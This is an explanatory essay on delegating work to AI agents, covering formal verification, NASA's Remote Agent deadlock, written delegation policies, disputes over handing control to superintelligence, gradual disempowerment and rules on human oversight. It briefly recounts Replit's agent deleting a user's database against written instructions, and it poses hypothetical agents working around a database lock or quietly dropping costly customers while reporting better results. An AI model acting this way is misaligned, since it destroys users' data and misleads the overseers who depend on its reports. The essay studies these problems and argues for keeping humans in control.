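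Take the goal "Merging accounts must not lose any orders", and let *O*(*a*) be the set of orders in account *a*. One possible specification is that, whenever the program merges accounts *a* and *b* into account *c*,

*O*(*c*) = *O*(*a*) ∪ *O*(*b*)

and the orders in every other account stay the same. An engineer or an AI model then describes the program in a language that a proof checker can process, and constructs a proof that it meets the specification for every possible database. The checker verifies each step.

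Such a proof would cover only order histories. A program that merged a father's account with his son's and then emailed them both would satisfy the specification, which has no conditions about emails or who owns the accounts.

Cryptography is much better suited to proof because a published standard already defines what the algorithm should compute, while no comparable standard defines when two customers are the same person. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* describes converting the published standard into a formal specification, converting the program into a mathematical model, and proving that the two agree.

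Until recently, proofs about real software also took too much work for most purposes. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) puts the effort at about 20 person-years for seL4, the core of an operating system, and about three for CompCert, which translates C programs into machine code.

AI has greatly reduced this cost. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that its model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries, in a project with the company Theorem. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests programs by feeding them huge numbers of varied inputs and watching for crashes.

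The Anthropic team turned existing tests into statements to prove. A fuzz test can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs, since there are more than 2<sup>500,000,000</sup> possible 64-megabyte files. The proofs cover all inputs below that size. Claude also found bugs that had gone undetected for years in libraries already tested with fuzzers.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs that apply to 239 specified entry points, the places where the tests feed input into the libraries. The proofs show that the compiled programs exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, provided that the processor and the Linux operating system behave as they do in the mathematical model.

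This is a strong guarantee about crashes, which attackers often exploit. It generally doesn't show that a library gives the right answer. The proof could still hold for a library that always read 3 April as 4 March without crashing, and an accounts agent that relied on it might merge the records of a father and son because their birthdays appeared to match.

### A deadlock aboard Deep Space 1

NASA's 1999 Remote Agent experiment shows how a proof can miss a fault because it covers the wrong part of a program. Remote Agent was an AI system that controlled the spacecraft Deep Space 1 for short periods. Its planner turned goals into a schedule of tasks, its executive carried them out, and its diagnosis program inferred the state of the hardware and suggested repairs.

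Most spacecraft of the time followed timed instructions. *Trusted Autonomy for Spaceflight Systems* (Freed, Bonasso and colleagues) gives the example of an order to turn a thruster on at a particular tenth of a second and another to turn it off 2.3 seconds later. With Remote Agent, operators could state goals instead. *Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000) lists two for the flight: spend an hour each day determining the spacecraft's orbit, and run the ion engine for at most 12 hours. For the orbit work, the planner had to choose asteroids to photograph, turn the spacecraft to point its camera at them, and schedule the pictures.

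The mission also limited what the software could damage. Remote Agent controlled only some of the spacecraft's systems, although Freed and colleagues note that the original plan was to give it full control for the whole mission. A single command from the ground or from the spacecraft's fault protection could disable it.

Two years before the flight, a NASA team had verified part of the executive. *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, by Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, describes how the team used the model checker SPIN, a program that explores every order in which simultaneous tasks can interrupt one another. Faults caused by these interruptions are hard to find by testing because they may depend on two events happening almost at once.

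The team concentrated on the table in which tasks lock the equipment they need, so that one task does not switch off a camera that another is using. They spent 12 person-weeks reducing about 3,000 lines of code to a 500-line model with a limited number of tasks. Then they checked whether each task releases all its locks before it ends, and whether every task that depends on a locked condition stops if that condition fails aboard the spacecraft.

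SPIN found five errors, four of which broke these properties. One of the four was in a process that checked for new events and went to sleep if there were none. If an event arrived after the check but before the process fell asleep, the process slept through it. The team recommended putting the check and the decision to sleep in a critical section, a stretch of code that other tasks can't interrupt.

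Remote Agent took control of Deep Space 1 on Monday 17 May 1999. It produced a plan, photographed asteroids, dealt with a simulated camera fault and started the ion engine. Around 7 a.m. on Tuesday, the operators realised it had not switched the engine off as planned. Two parts of the executive had deadlocked, each waiting for an event that only the other could produce. The spacecraft was in no apparent danger, and the operators used low-level commands to gather information before stopping the experiment.

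The cause was the same kind of error that SPIN had found in 1997, but in a different part of the executive, written after the first verification ended. The 1997 team also lacked the mandate and resources to check everything, because its job was to evaluate the method rather than validate Remote Agent.

The deadlock had never occurred in thousands of runs on the ground. Even 3,000 runs without a deadlock would have shown only that it occurred in fewer than about one in 1,000 runs under ground conditions, and the timing of simultaneous tasks can change with the environment. A model checker tries every order of events in the model, so it can find a deadlock that depends on rare timing.

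After the failure, the verification team tried to find the error without help from the engineers who had already diagnosed it. They received the code on Friday, picked out about 700 suspicious lines, and used a model checker to demonstrate the deadlock by Sunday morning. This doesn't show that they would have found the error before the flight, because they knew that something had gone wrong with communication between two processes, and they recognised the pattern from 1997.

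Meanwhile, the Remote Agent team had written a repair. The mission's managers declined to send it to the spacecraft because the team had not had time to test it thoroughly and the fault was unlikely to recur. *Dr. Marc Rayman's Mission Log* notes that it was easy to give Remote Agent new goals, and the team prepared a six-hour experiment overnight.

Remote Agent ran it on Friday and met the rest of its objectives, despite another fault. A message about the ion engine got lost, so the software's estimate of the engine's state no longer matched reality, though this turned out to be harmless. The team had known that lost messages could cause trouble but had considered a solution beyond the experiment's scope. A proof that the planner and executive never deadlocked would not have prevented this error, because both could have worked correctly from false information.

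Bernard and colleagues recommended verifying the general-purpose parts of Remote Agent, since later missions could reuse them and share the cost. Each mission would still need its own description of the spacecraft, and someone would have to check its accuracy.

### A written policy for delegation

An organisation that combines limits, safeguards and proofs needs a record of what each should cover. In *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary*, Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma (2026) propose an Agentic Delegation Policy for this purpose. They argue that decisions about an agent's authority are hard to review because developers often leave them scattered across prompts, tool settings and other places.

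Before writing a policy, a team would have to justify using an agent at all. It would consider whether the steps are unpredictable, the information is unstructured, the work involves acting on several systems, people can check progress, and people can contain any harm. The team would also state in advance how much better the agent must be than a simpler alternative. For a hospital discharge agent, the proposed threshold is a 20% reduction over 90 patient episodes, measured against current practice. In a second example, an agent that comments on programmers' code fails four of the six criteria, so the team uses a simpler system.

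By these criteria, exact duplicates in the customer accounts don't need an agent, because an ordinary script can merge them. An agent might be justified for the forty doubtful pairs if the evidence is spread across emails, invoices and handwritten notes.

The policy itself has six parts. The examples in the table apply them to the accounts.

| Part | What it specifies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The goal, the test of success and when to stop | Stop after three failed attempts at a merge, or at midnight on Thursday |
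| Authority | What the agent may do alone, only propose, or never do | Read records alone, propose merges for the doubtful pairs, and never send an email |
| Information and memory | Which sources to trust and how long to keep information | Trust invoices over typed addresses, and delete notes about customers after the job |
| Coordination | When to ask, hand over or refer a conflict to a person | Ask the user if two records give different dates of birth |
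| Assurance | Monitoring, logs and attempts to break the system | Log every merge, and test the agent on a customer note that contains false instructions |
| Evolution | What to retest after a change | Before a new model goes live, test every limit on its authority again |

Like Miller's scheme, the authority section grades different actions separately, but it uses three grades instead of seven. An autonomy certificate, by contrast, would set one ceiling for the whole agent. The coordination section can also forbid combinations of tools. Reading customer records and posting to a public website may each be harmless, but an agent that can do both could publish customers' addresses.

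Arora and colleagues want the policy to state when the agent must stop, because developers who leave this out have in effect told it to keep trying. With such a rule, an agent that finds a database locked would have to hand the problem back after a few failed attempts instead of searching for a way around the lock.

The policy is still a document, so its effect depends on how developers implement each line. "Never send an email" is only a warning, like Lemkin's, if they put it in the agent's prompt, but it becomes an enforced limit if they also remove the agent's access to the mail server. Developers can already turn some parts of the policy, such as tool permissions and approval steps, into working controls. Arora and colleagues leave automatic translation of the rest, including the meaning of the agent's purpose, to future research.

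There is also no evidence yet that such policies prevent failures. Arora and colleagues consulted two senior practitioners and worked through two examples, but have not tried the scheme on a real system. A long policy could give managers false confidence if nobody tests whether the controls match it.

### When the specification is wrong

None of these methods shows whether the specification matches the user's intent. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that this and choosing a good model and assumptions have become the bottleneck now that proofs are easier to produce. They work for a company that offers formal verification, so they have an interest in calling this skill scarce, but their argument holds regardless, because a proof checker only compares a program with its specification and can't detect that the user wanted something else. Keles (2026), in *Formal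 Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about the technology but isn't reassured to hear that someone has verified a system, partly because people mean many different things by that.

Some of the resulting faults are hard for software to detect. A logic bug is a conflict between what a program does and the implicit rules for how it should work. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) explains that such bugs rarely cause the failures that automated tools detect. Merging Anna and Tom Reid's accounts would be a logic bug if the user wanted one account per person. The program wouldn't crash, no order would disappear, and the duplicate count would fall as expected.

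"The same person" is especially hard to specify because the database contains names, addresses and dates, not people. The company can choose a rule, such as merging accounts that share a full name and a date of birth, and someone can prove that the program follows it. But to learn how often the rule correctly identifies the same person, the company has to examine real customers.

Having an AI model write both the specification and the program saves work, but the same misunderstanding can then appear in both. If the model wrongly treats accounts that share an email address as duplicates, it may specify that they be merged, write a program that merges them, and correctly prove that the program meets the specification. The program will then merge Anna's and Tom's accounts even though the proof is valid.

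Users can find gaps in a specification by looking for absurd programs that satisfy it. If it requires only that no order is lost, a program that does nothing satisfies it, and so does one that merges every customer into a single account. Each example shows the user a condition to add. Formalising a goal can also expose unstated assumptions, which Tolmach and Klaus count among its main benefits. But someone still has to recognise that a result is absurd, and a user who has forgotten that some customers keep separate home and business accounts may see nothing wrong when the program merges them.

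Prohibitions are often easier to specify than goals because they need to describe only one kind of harm, not everything the user wants. During a merge of duplicate customer records, the mail server can enforce "send no email" without defining a duplicate. But the rule stops matching the user's intent if a customer places an order during the merge and needs a receipt.

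## What people are expected to do as commands grow broader

A company whose agent is good at merging duplicate accounts might next ask it to manage the whole customer database, then to run customer service, and finally to keep customers happy at a lower cost. Each command shifts more decisions from the staff to the agent. Researchers and AI companies disagree about what people will do when most commands are this broad, and about whether people will still be in charge.

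### Specifying and controlling

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, expect people to stay in charge of AI systems and to spend more of their time instructing and controlling them. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations are slow to rearrange their work around a new tool. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan predicts that most tasks will eventually consist of instructing and controlling AI, and notes that the industrial revolution redefined work almost as completely.

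This prediction assumes that people can supervise systems much more capable than today's. Narayanan argues that "most tasks aren't like chess". People lose to computers at chess because they can't calculate as far ahead. In writing, there may be little room to improve on a very good author, and in medical research the main limit is existing knowledge, which faster thinking alone can't expand. If most work is like writing or medical research, even a very advanced system might not outclass people so much that they couldn't judge its results.

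*AI is not normal technology*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, objects that a technology can spread gradually and still be unlike earlier ones. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points to an interview in which Narayanan seems to imagine chief executives leaving most of their big decisions to AI, which would mean they specify very little. Landymore (2026) mentions in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that AI has written a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so human mathematicians were evidently nowhere near the limit of what is possible. But mathematics, like chess, requires no experiments, so the proof is weaker evidence about how far people are from the limit in medicine or customer relations.

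A more practical objection is that people may have the job of controlling AI without being able to do it, since reviewers often miss an agent's silent mistakes. But Narayanan and Kapoor's idea of control also includes audits, narrow permissions and automatic cut-offs, some of which work even when nobody is paying attention. Somebody still has to choose those limits well, which is the sort of work they predict people will do.

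### A ban on full autonomy

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), then at the AI company Hugging Face, say developers should stop short of full autonomy. Their paper, *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, ranks systems by how much control the model has over what a program does. At the lowest level, the model only processes text. At higher levels, it chooses which tools to use and whether to take another step. At the highest, it writes and runs new code without predefined constraints. Mitchell and colleagues argue that each higher level takes some control away from people and so increases the risk to them.

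One of their examples is a false alarm in 1980, when US warning computers reported that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. People compared the report with data from other warning systems and found it was wrong. A system authorized to retaliate by itself might not have made that comparison.

But keeping a person in control can also lead to deaths. Waymo's cars, which have nobody on board ready to take over, have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Mitchell and colleagues could answer that these cars are not fully autonomous in their sense, because they keep to approved areas and can call on remote staff. But that reasoning would also allow a coding agent that writes and runs its own programs inside a sandbox. The proposal makes a stronger case for giving every agent limits it can't remove than for requiring a person to approve what it does within them.

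### Losing influence without a takeover

People could keep the power to stop any particular agent and still lose influence over society. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how this might happen. People influence companies and governments through purchases and votes, but also because these institutions need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI does the work and fights the wars, that need disappears. A government that gets most of its money by taxing AI companies has less reason to keep its citizens content, much as some oil-rich states can ignore theirs.

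The losses could reinforce one another, even if no AI system seized power or disobeyed its user. Companies that grew rich from AI could lobby for laws that suit them, and those laws could make it easier to replace more people.

The same thing could happen in a single company. Each manager who hands a decision to an agent may be acting sensibly, because the agent is faster and usually right. A manager who refuses may lose business to competitors. Ten years later, the company's rules could still allow people to overrule the agent, but there might be nobody left who knows the customers well enough to do so.

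People with obedient AI systems could ask them for help in noticing and resisting the trend. An honest AI adviser would warn voters that their government was becoming less dependent on them, and they could still respond with their votes. Kulveit and colleagues think this knowledge may not be enough, because a company or country that holds back alone will fall behind those that don't. The outcome isn't inevitable, but avoiding it depends on people agreeing to act together while institutions still need them. Nobody has yet measured how quickly that need is declining.

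### Research with fewer researchers

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects much faster change than Narayanan and Kapoor. In its best-known work, the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, AI agents become better than people at virtually every task within two years, according to Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn’t magic. It’s just weird* (2025). In the group's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of 10 November 2026, all the authors thought AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown. Their estimates of the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 ranged from 35% to 65%.

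On this forecast, people have a year or two to decide what their role will be. A laboratory could give a command as broad as "build a better model", and the system might produce results faster than anyone could understand them.

The main evidence for the new dates is an estimate of how much AI already speeds up one laboratory's research. AI can speed up researchers without being able to replace them, and OpenAI's agents still can't complete most four-to-eight-hour tasks without help. But their success rate nearly tripled between March and October, so the current rate is a poor guide to what agents will do in a year.

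The forecast also depends on what companies choose to do. Landymore reports that Anthropic has delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks. It will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones. Neither delay alone would change a forecast by much.

### The dispute of November 2026

Some people who build AI doubt that anyone will keep control of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In an October 2026 lecture, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, described a "silent consensus" in the industry that AI will take increasing control of companies and governments. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) quotes Ball as saying that people share an intuition that this is inevitable, not a belief that it is good. Ball published the lecture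 in November as *The Silent Consensus*, with a note that the views were personal. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, recounts a conversation with a developer at a large AI company who did not prefer a future under a benevolent AI but saw no other possibility once superintelligence exists.

On 25 November, Axios reported that a favourable version of this view was common at Anthropic. According to *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026), some employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems once doing so is safe. The report relies on unnamed people familiar with internal discussions and gives no figure for how many employees agree. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had often argued for human control, and that the company trains Claude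 not to undermine human oversight.

Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI. He called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea", as quoted in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026). He distinguished this from letting AI complete a whole task, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. In *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, Mills reports that Amodei thinks giving AI more freedom in such tasks is clearly desirable in many cases and will save lives, but that society may need to slow or stop some uses to protect jobs. He would also limit how independently AI develops more powerful AI.

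Axios stood by its report. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that Amodei's reply did not address his earlier remarks on the subject. The earlier remarks that Axios listed differ considerably in what people would give up.

| What Amodei had said | What AI would decide | What people would still decide |
|---|---|---|
| In "life-critical" cases, society will want to turn decisions over to AI (February 2026) | How to keep someone safe | What counts as safe enough |
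| Democracies may eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries use them first (February 2026) | Which targets to attack | Whether to fight, and for what |
| AI systems may lead research groups and give orders to people (2024) | Which experiments to run, and perhaps which questions to study | Which research to pay for |
| In one possible economy, AI would share out resources according to what it thinks worth rewarding in people (2024) | Who gets what, and why | Possibly only the values it starts from |

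The first two remarks are consistent with Amodei's distinction between tasks and governance, but the last is hard to reconcile with it. However, he was describing a possible economy rather than recommending one, and he had also said that people will want to stay in charge in many cases even if they make worse decisions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, finds the reply consistent with everything else Amodei has said in public. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks Amodei's writing supports the opposite reading and that other leaders at Anthropic have been more explicit.

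In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They would rather never build it than give up human control. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes their warning that people may be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it is far beyond human understanding.

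Altman and Brockman would let the limits rise as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, but require a laboratory to show that it has enough safeguards before passing each one. They think the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Constantin, in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that they do not propose a level for that limit or say who would check that laboratories comply.

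Mowshowitz objects that opponents of a handover have no worked-out alternative. He thinks every other plan is at least as bad as a handover, except not building superintelligence. Altman and Brockman could reply that a strict enough limit would amount to not building it for as long as the limit lasted, but this depends on details they have left open.

The two companies disagree less than they appear to in the argument. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that Altman also called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". Both companies sell agents that do longer and longer tasks alone, and each has a commercial reason to look like the one that puts people first.

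### Handing over a task and handing over the goal

A user who delegates a task, such as "Merge the duplicate accounts," still decides what counts as success. The system makes that decision when the user also delegates the choice of goals, as in "Decide what this company should do for its customers."

Many broad commands do some of each. An agent told to keep customers happy at a lower cost has to decide how much unhappiness to accept for a given saving. It might stop serving customers in remote areas, whose deliveries cost the most, and report higher average satisfaction and lower costs. The user didn't ask it to choose which customers matter, but it couldn't carry out the command without choosing. The user can make that choice instead by stating it as a constraint, if they notice that the agent is making it.

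Whether people can take back what they have delegated matters as much as what they delegated. A company's board lets a chief executive choose the strategy, which is a large part of the goal, but the board can dismiss the executive. It can do this because it has other sources of information and other people could do the job. If only its agents understood the business, the board would keep its legal power but be much less able to use it. Kulveit and colleagues describe this kind of loss, and Altman and Brockman's limits are partly meant to prevent it.

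AI research is an early test of which decisions companies leave to people. In September 2026 OpenAI said that its staff still set research priorities, judged which results to pursue and decided whether to deploy a system. High-level planning made up a minimal share of the work they gave to agents. But Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that the company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which could set its own research questions with less human input. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that the hard part of automating research is keeping people involved. He also wrote that reading the reasoning models write down as they work, a main method of checking their intentions, is becoming less reliable.

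### Answering for a command

Suppose the accounts agent deletes the order histories at 3 a.m. The user gave the command, the agent chose to delete the histories, the developer built the agent, and the company gave it access to the database. Whether the user should be held responsible for the loss depends on their position when they gave the command.

Devitt (2023) examines the same problem for military commanders in *Meaningful Human Command*. To be morally responsible, a person must decide freely, know the circumstances, be able to act on their intent, and foresee the consequences reasonably well. According to *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), Sterz and colleagues hold that a person needs four things to oversee AI effectively: the power to affect what happens, access to the relevant information, self-control, and suitable intentions.

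The table applies conditions like these to a user whose agent has made bad merges.

| Condition | The user is responsible if | The user has a good excuse if |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | They knew that the agent matches accounts by surname and postcode | The developer told them that it also checks dates of birth, and it doesn't |
| Foresight | Tests had shown that about 1% of merges are wrong | The developer changed the matching rule overnight without notice |
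| Ability to stop it | They could have capped the number of merges | The software offered no cap and no way to cancel |
| Free choice | They decided to use the agent | Their manager ordered them to approve 2,000 merges in an hour |

A user can foresee that mistakes will happen without knowing which ones. Someone who knows that 1% of merges are wrong should expect some bad merges, and if they skip the backup, they have accepted the resulting losses on the customers' behalf.

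Users must be able to stop an agent quickly enough for the speed at which it works. If an agent makes 2,000 account merges in ten minutes and the user takes five minutes to notice a problem, the stop button prevents only half of them. A cap of 50 merges gives the user more control than the button, even when they aren't watching.

Jason Lemkin did not meet two of the four conditions when Replit's agent deleted his database, because he did not know the agent was working on live data and could not enforce a freeze. Replit could have changed both, so it bears much of the responsibility. Devitt borrows the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they barely controlled. A company puts an employee in this position if it names them the human overseer of an agent but does not give them the time or information to oversee it.

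### Orders written in advance

Devitt identifies three situations in which a commander can't follow events as they happen. Many machines may be acting at once. A machine may act too fast, as a missile defence system does. Or a machine may do so little for so long that nobody can keep paying attention, as when an underwater vehicle crosses an ocean at a few knots.

Devitt proposes that the commander do the careful thinking beforehand and record the result in an "advance control directive". This is modelled on the medical advance care directive, in which patients state what treatment they want if they later become unable to decide. The commander would first work with the system in simulations that slow down fast operations and speed up slow ones. They would consult experts on what might go wrong, then authorise a set of actions for a particular deployment. The directive would also cover failures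 to act, for example by stating whether a surveillance vessel should reveal its position to help a stranded boat.

The user of the accounts agent could prepare for Thursday night in a similar way, by running the agent on a copy of the database, looking closely at families who share an address, and writing down what the agent should do if the database locks. They could then reasonably claim to have made the night's decisions themselves, and would deserve a share of the blame if those decisions were bad.

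Doctors and lawyers give more weight to an advance care directive if the patient was well informed and discussed it several times with experts. By that standard, clicking "yes" on an approval prompt is poor evidence that anybody made a considered decision. Devitt adds that a commander given misleading or incomplete information has not really chosen freely.

Devitt acknowledges that medical directives are not an encouraging precedent. A lot of evidence suggests that they fail to improve the outcomes that matter, because a patient's condition changes quickly and few conversations cover what actually happens. Devitt hopes that machines will do better, since designers can restrict what machines do and the machines can't abandon the agreement. That may be true of a drone with a fixed program, but it is not true of an agent like Replit's, which broke its user's written instructions.

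A machine that follows its directive exactly can also fail. Devitt mentions the battle of Goose Green in the Falklands War, where a detailed, phased plan nearly led to disaster for the British forces. An advance directive therefore needs a rule for events it doesn't cover. For the accounts, that rule could be to stop and leave the database as it is, but a weapon or a vessel at sea may have no equally safe default.

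### Rules on human judgement

US military policy allows much of the human judgement to come before the machine acts. The 2023 version of Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. The directive requires such weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not ban them or require a person to approve each target.

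The directive also treats a commander's intent as a limit. A weapon must complete its attack within a time and area consistent with what the commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must end the attack or seek further input. This is close to what a user would want from an office agent. The weak point is the word "appropriate", which the directive leaves to be judged case by case. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants firmer rules. According to Devitt, it calls for effective human supervision, with timely intervention and deactivation, and for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

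Governments have not settled on either approach. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed on 21 November 2026 to start developing international rules, after 13 years of discussion. Experts have two years to draft them. The conference did not decide whether the rules would be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement.

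The European Union's AI Act, which does not apply to purely military systems, focuses on human control while a system is in use. For systems it classes as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants, Article 14 requires a design that lets people understand the system's limits, disregard its output and stop it. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. An agent that merges a shop's customer accounts would probably not count as high-risk.

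These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them until 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems such as hiring software, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have EU safety rules. The delay gives companies time to work out how to comply, which may be difficult. Under Article 14, for example, overseers are expected to remain aware of automation bias, but neither training nor instructions prevented that bias in the experiments.
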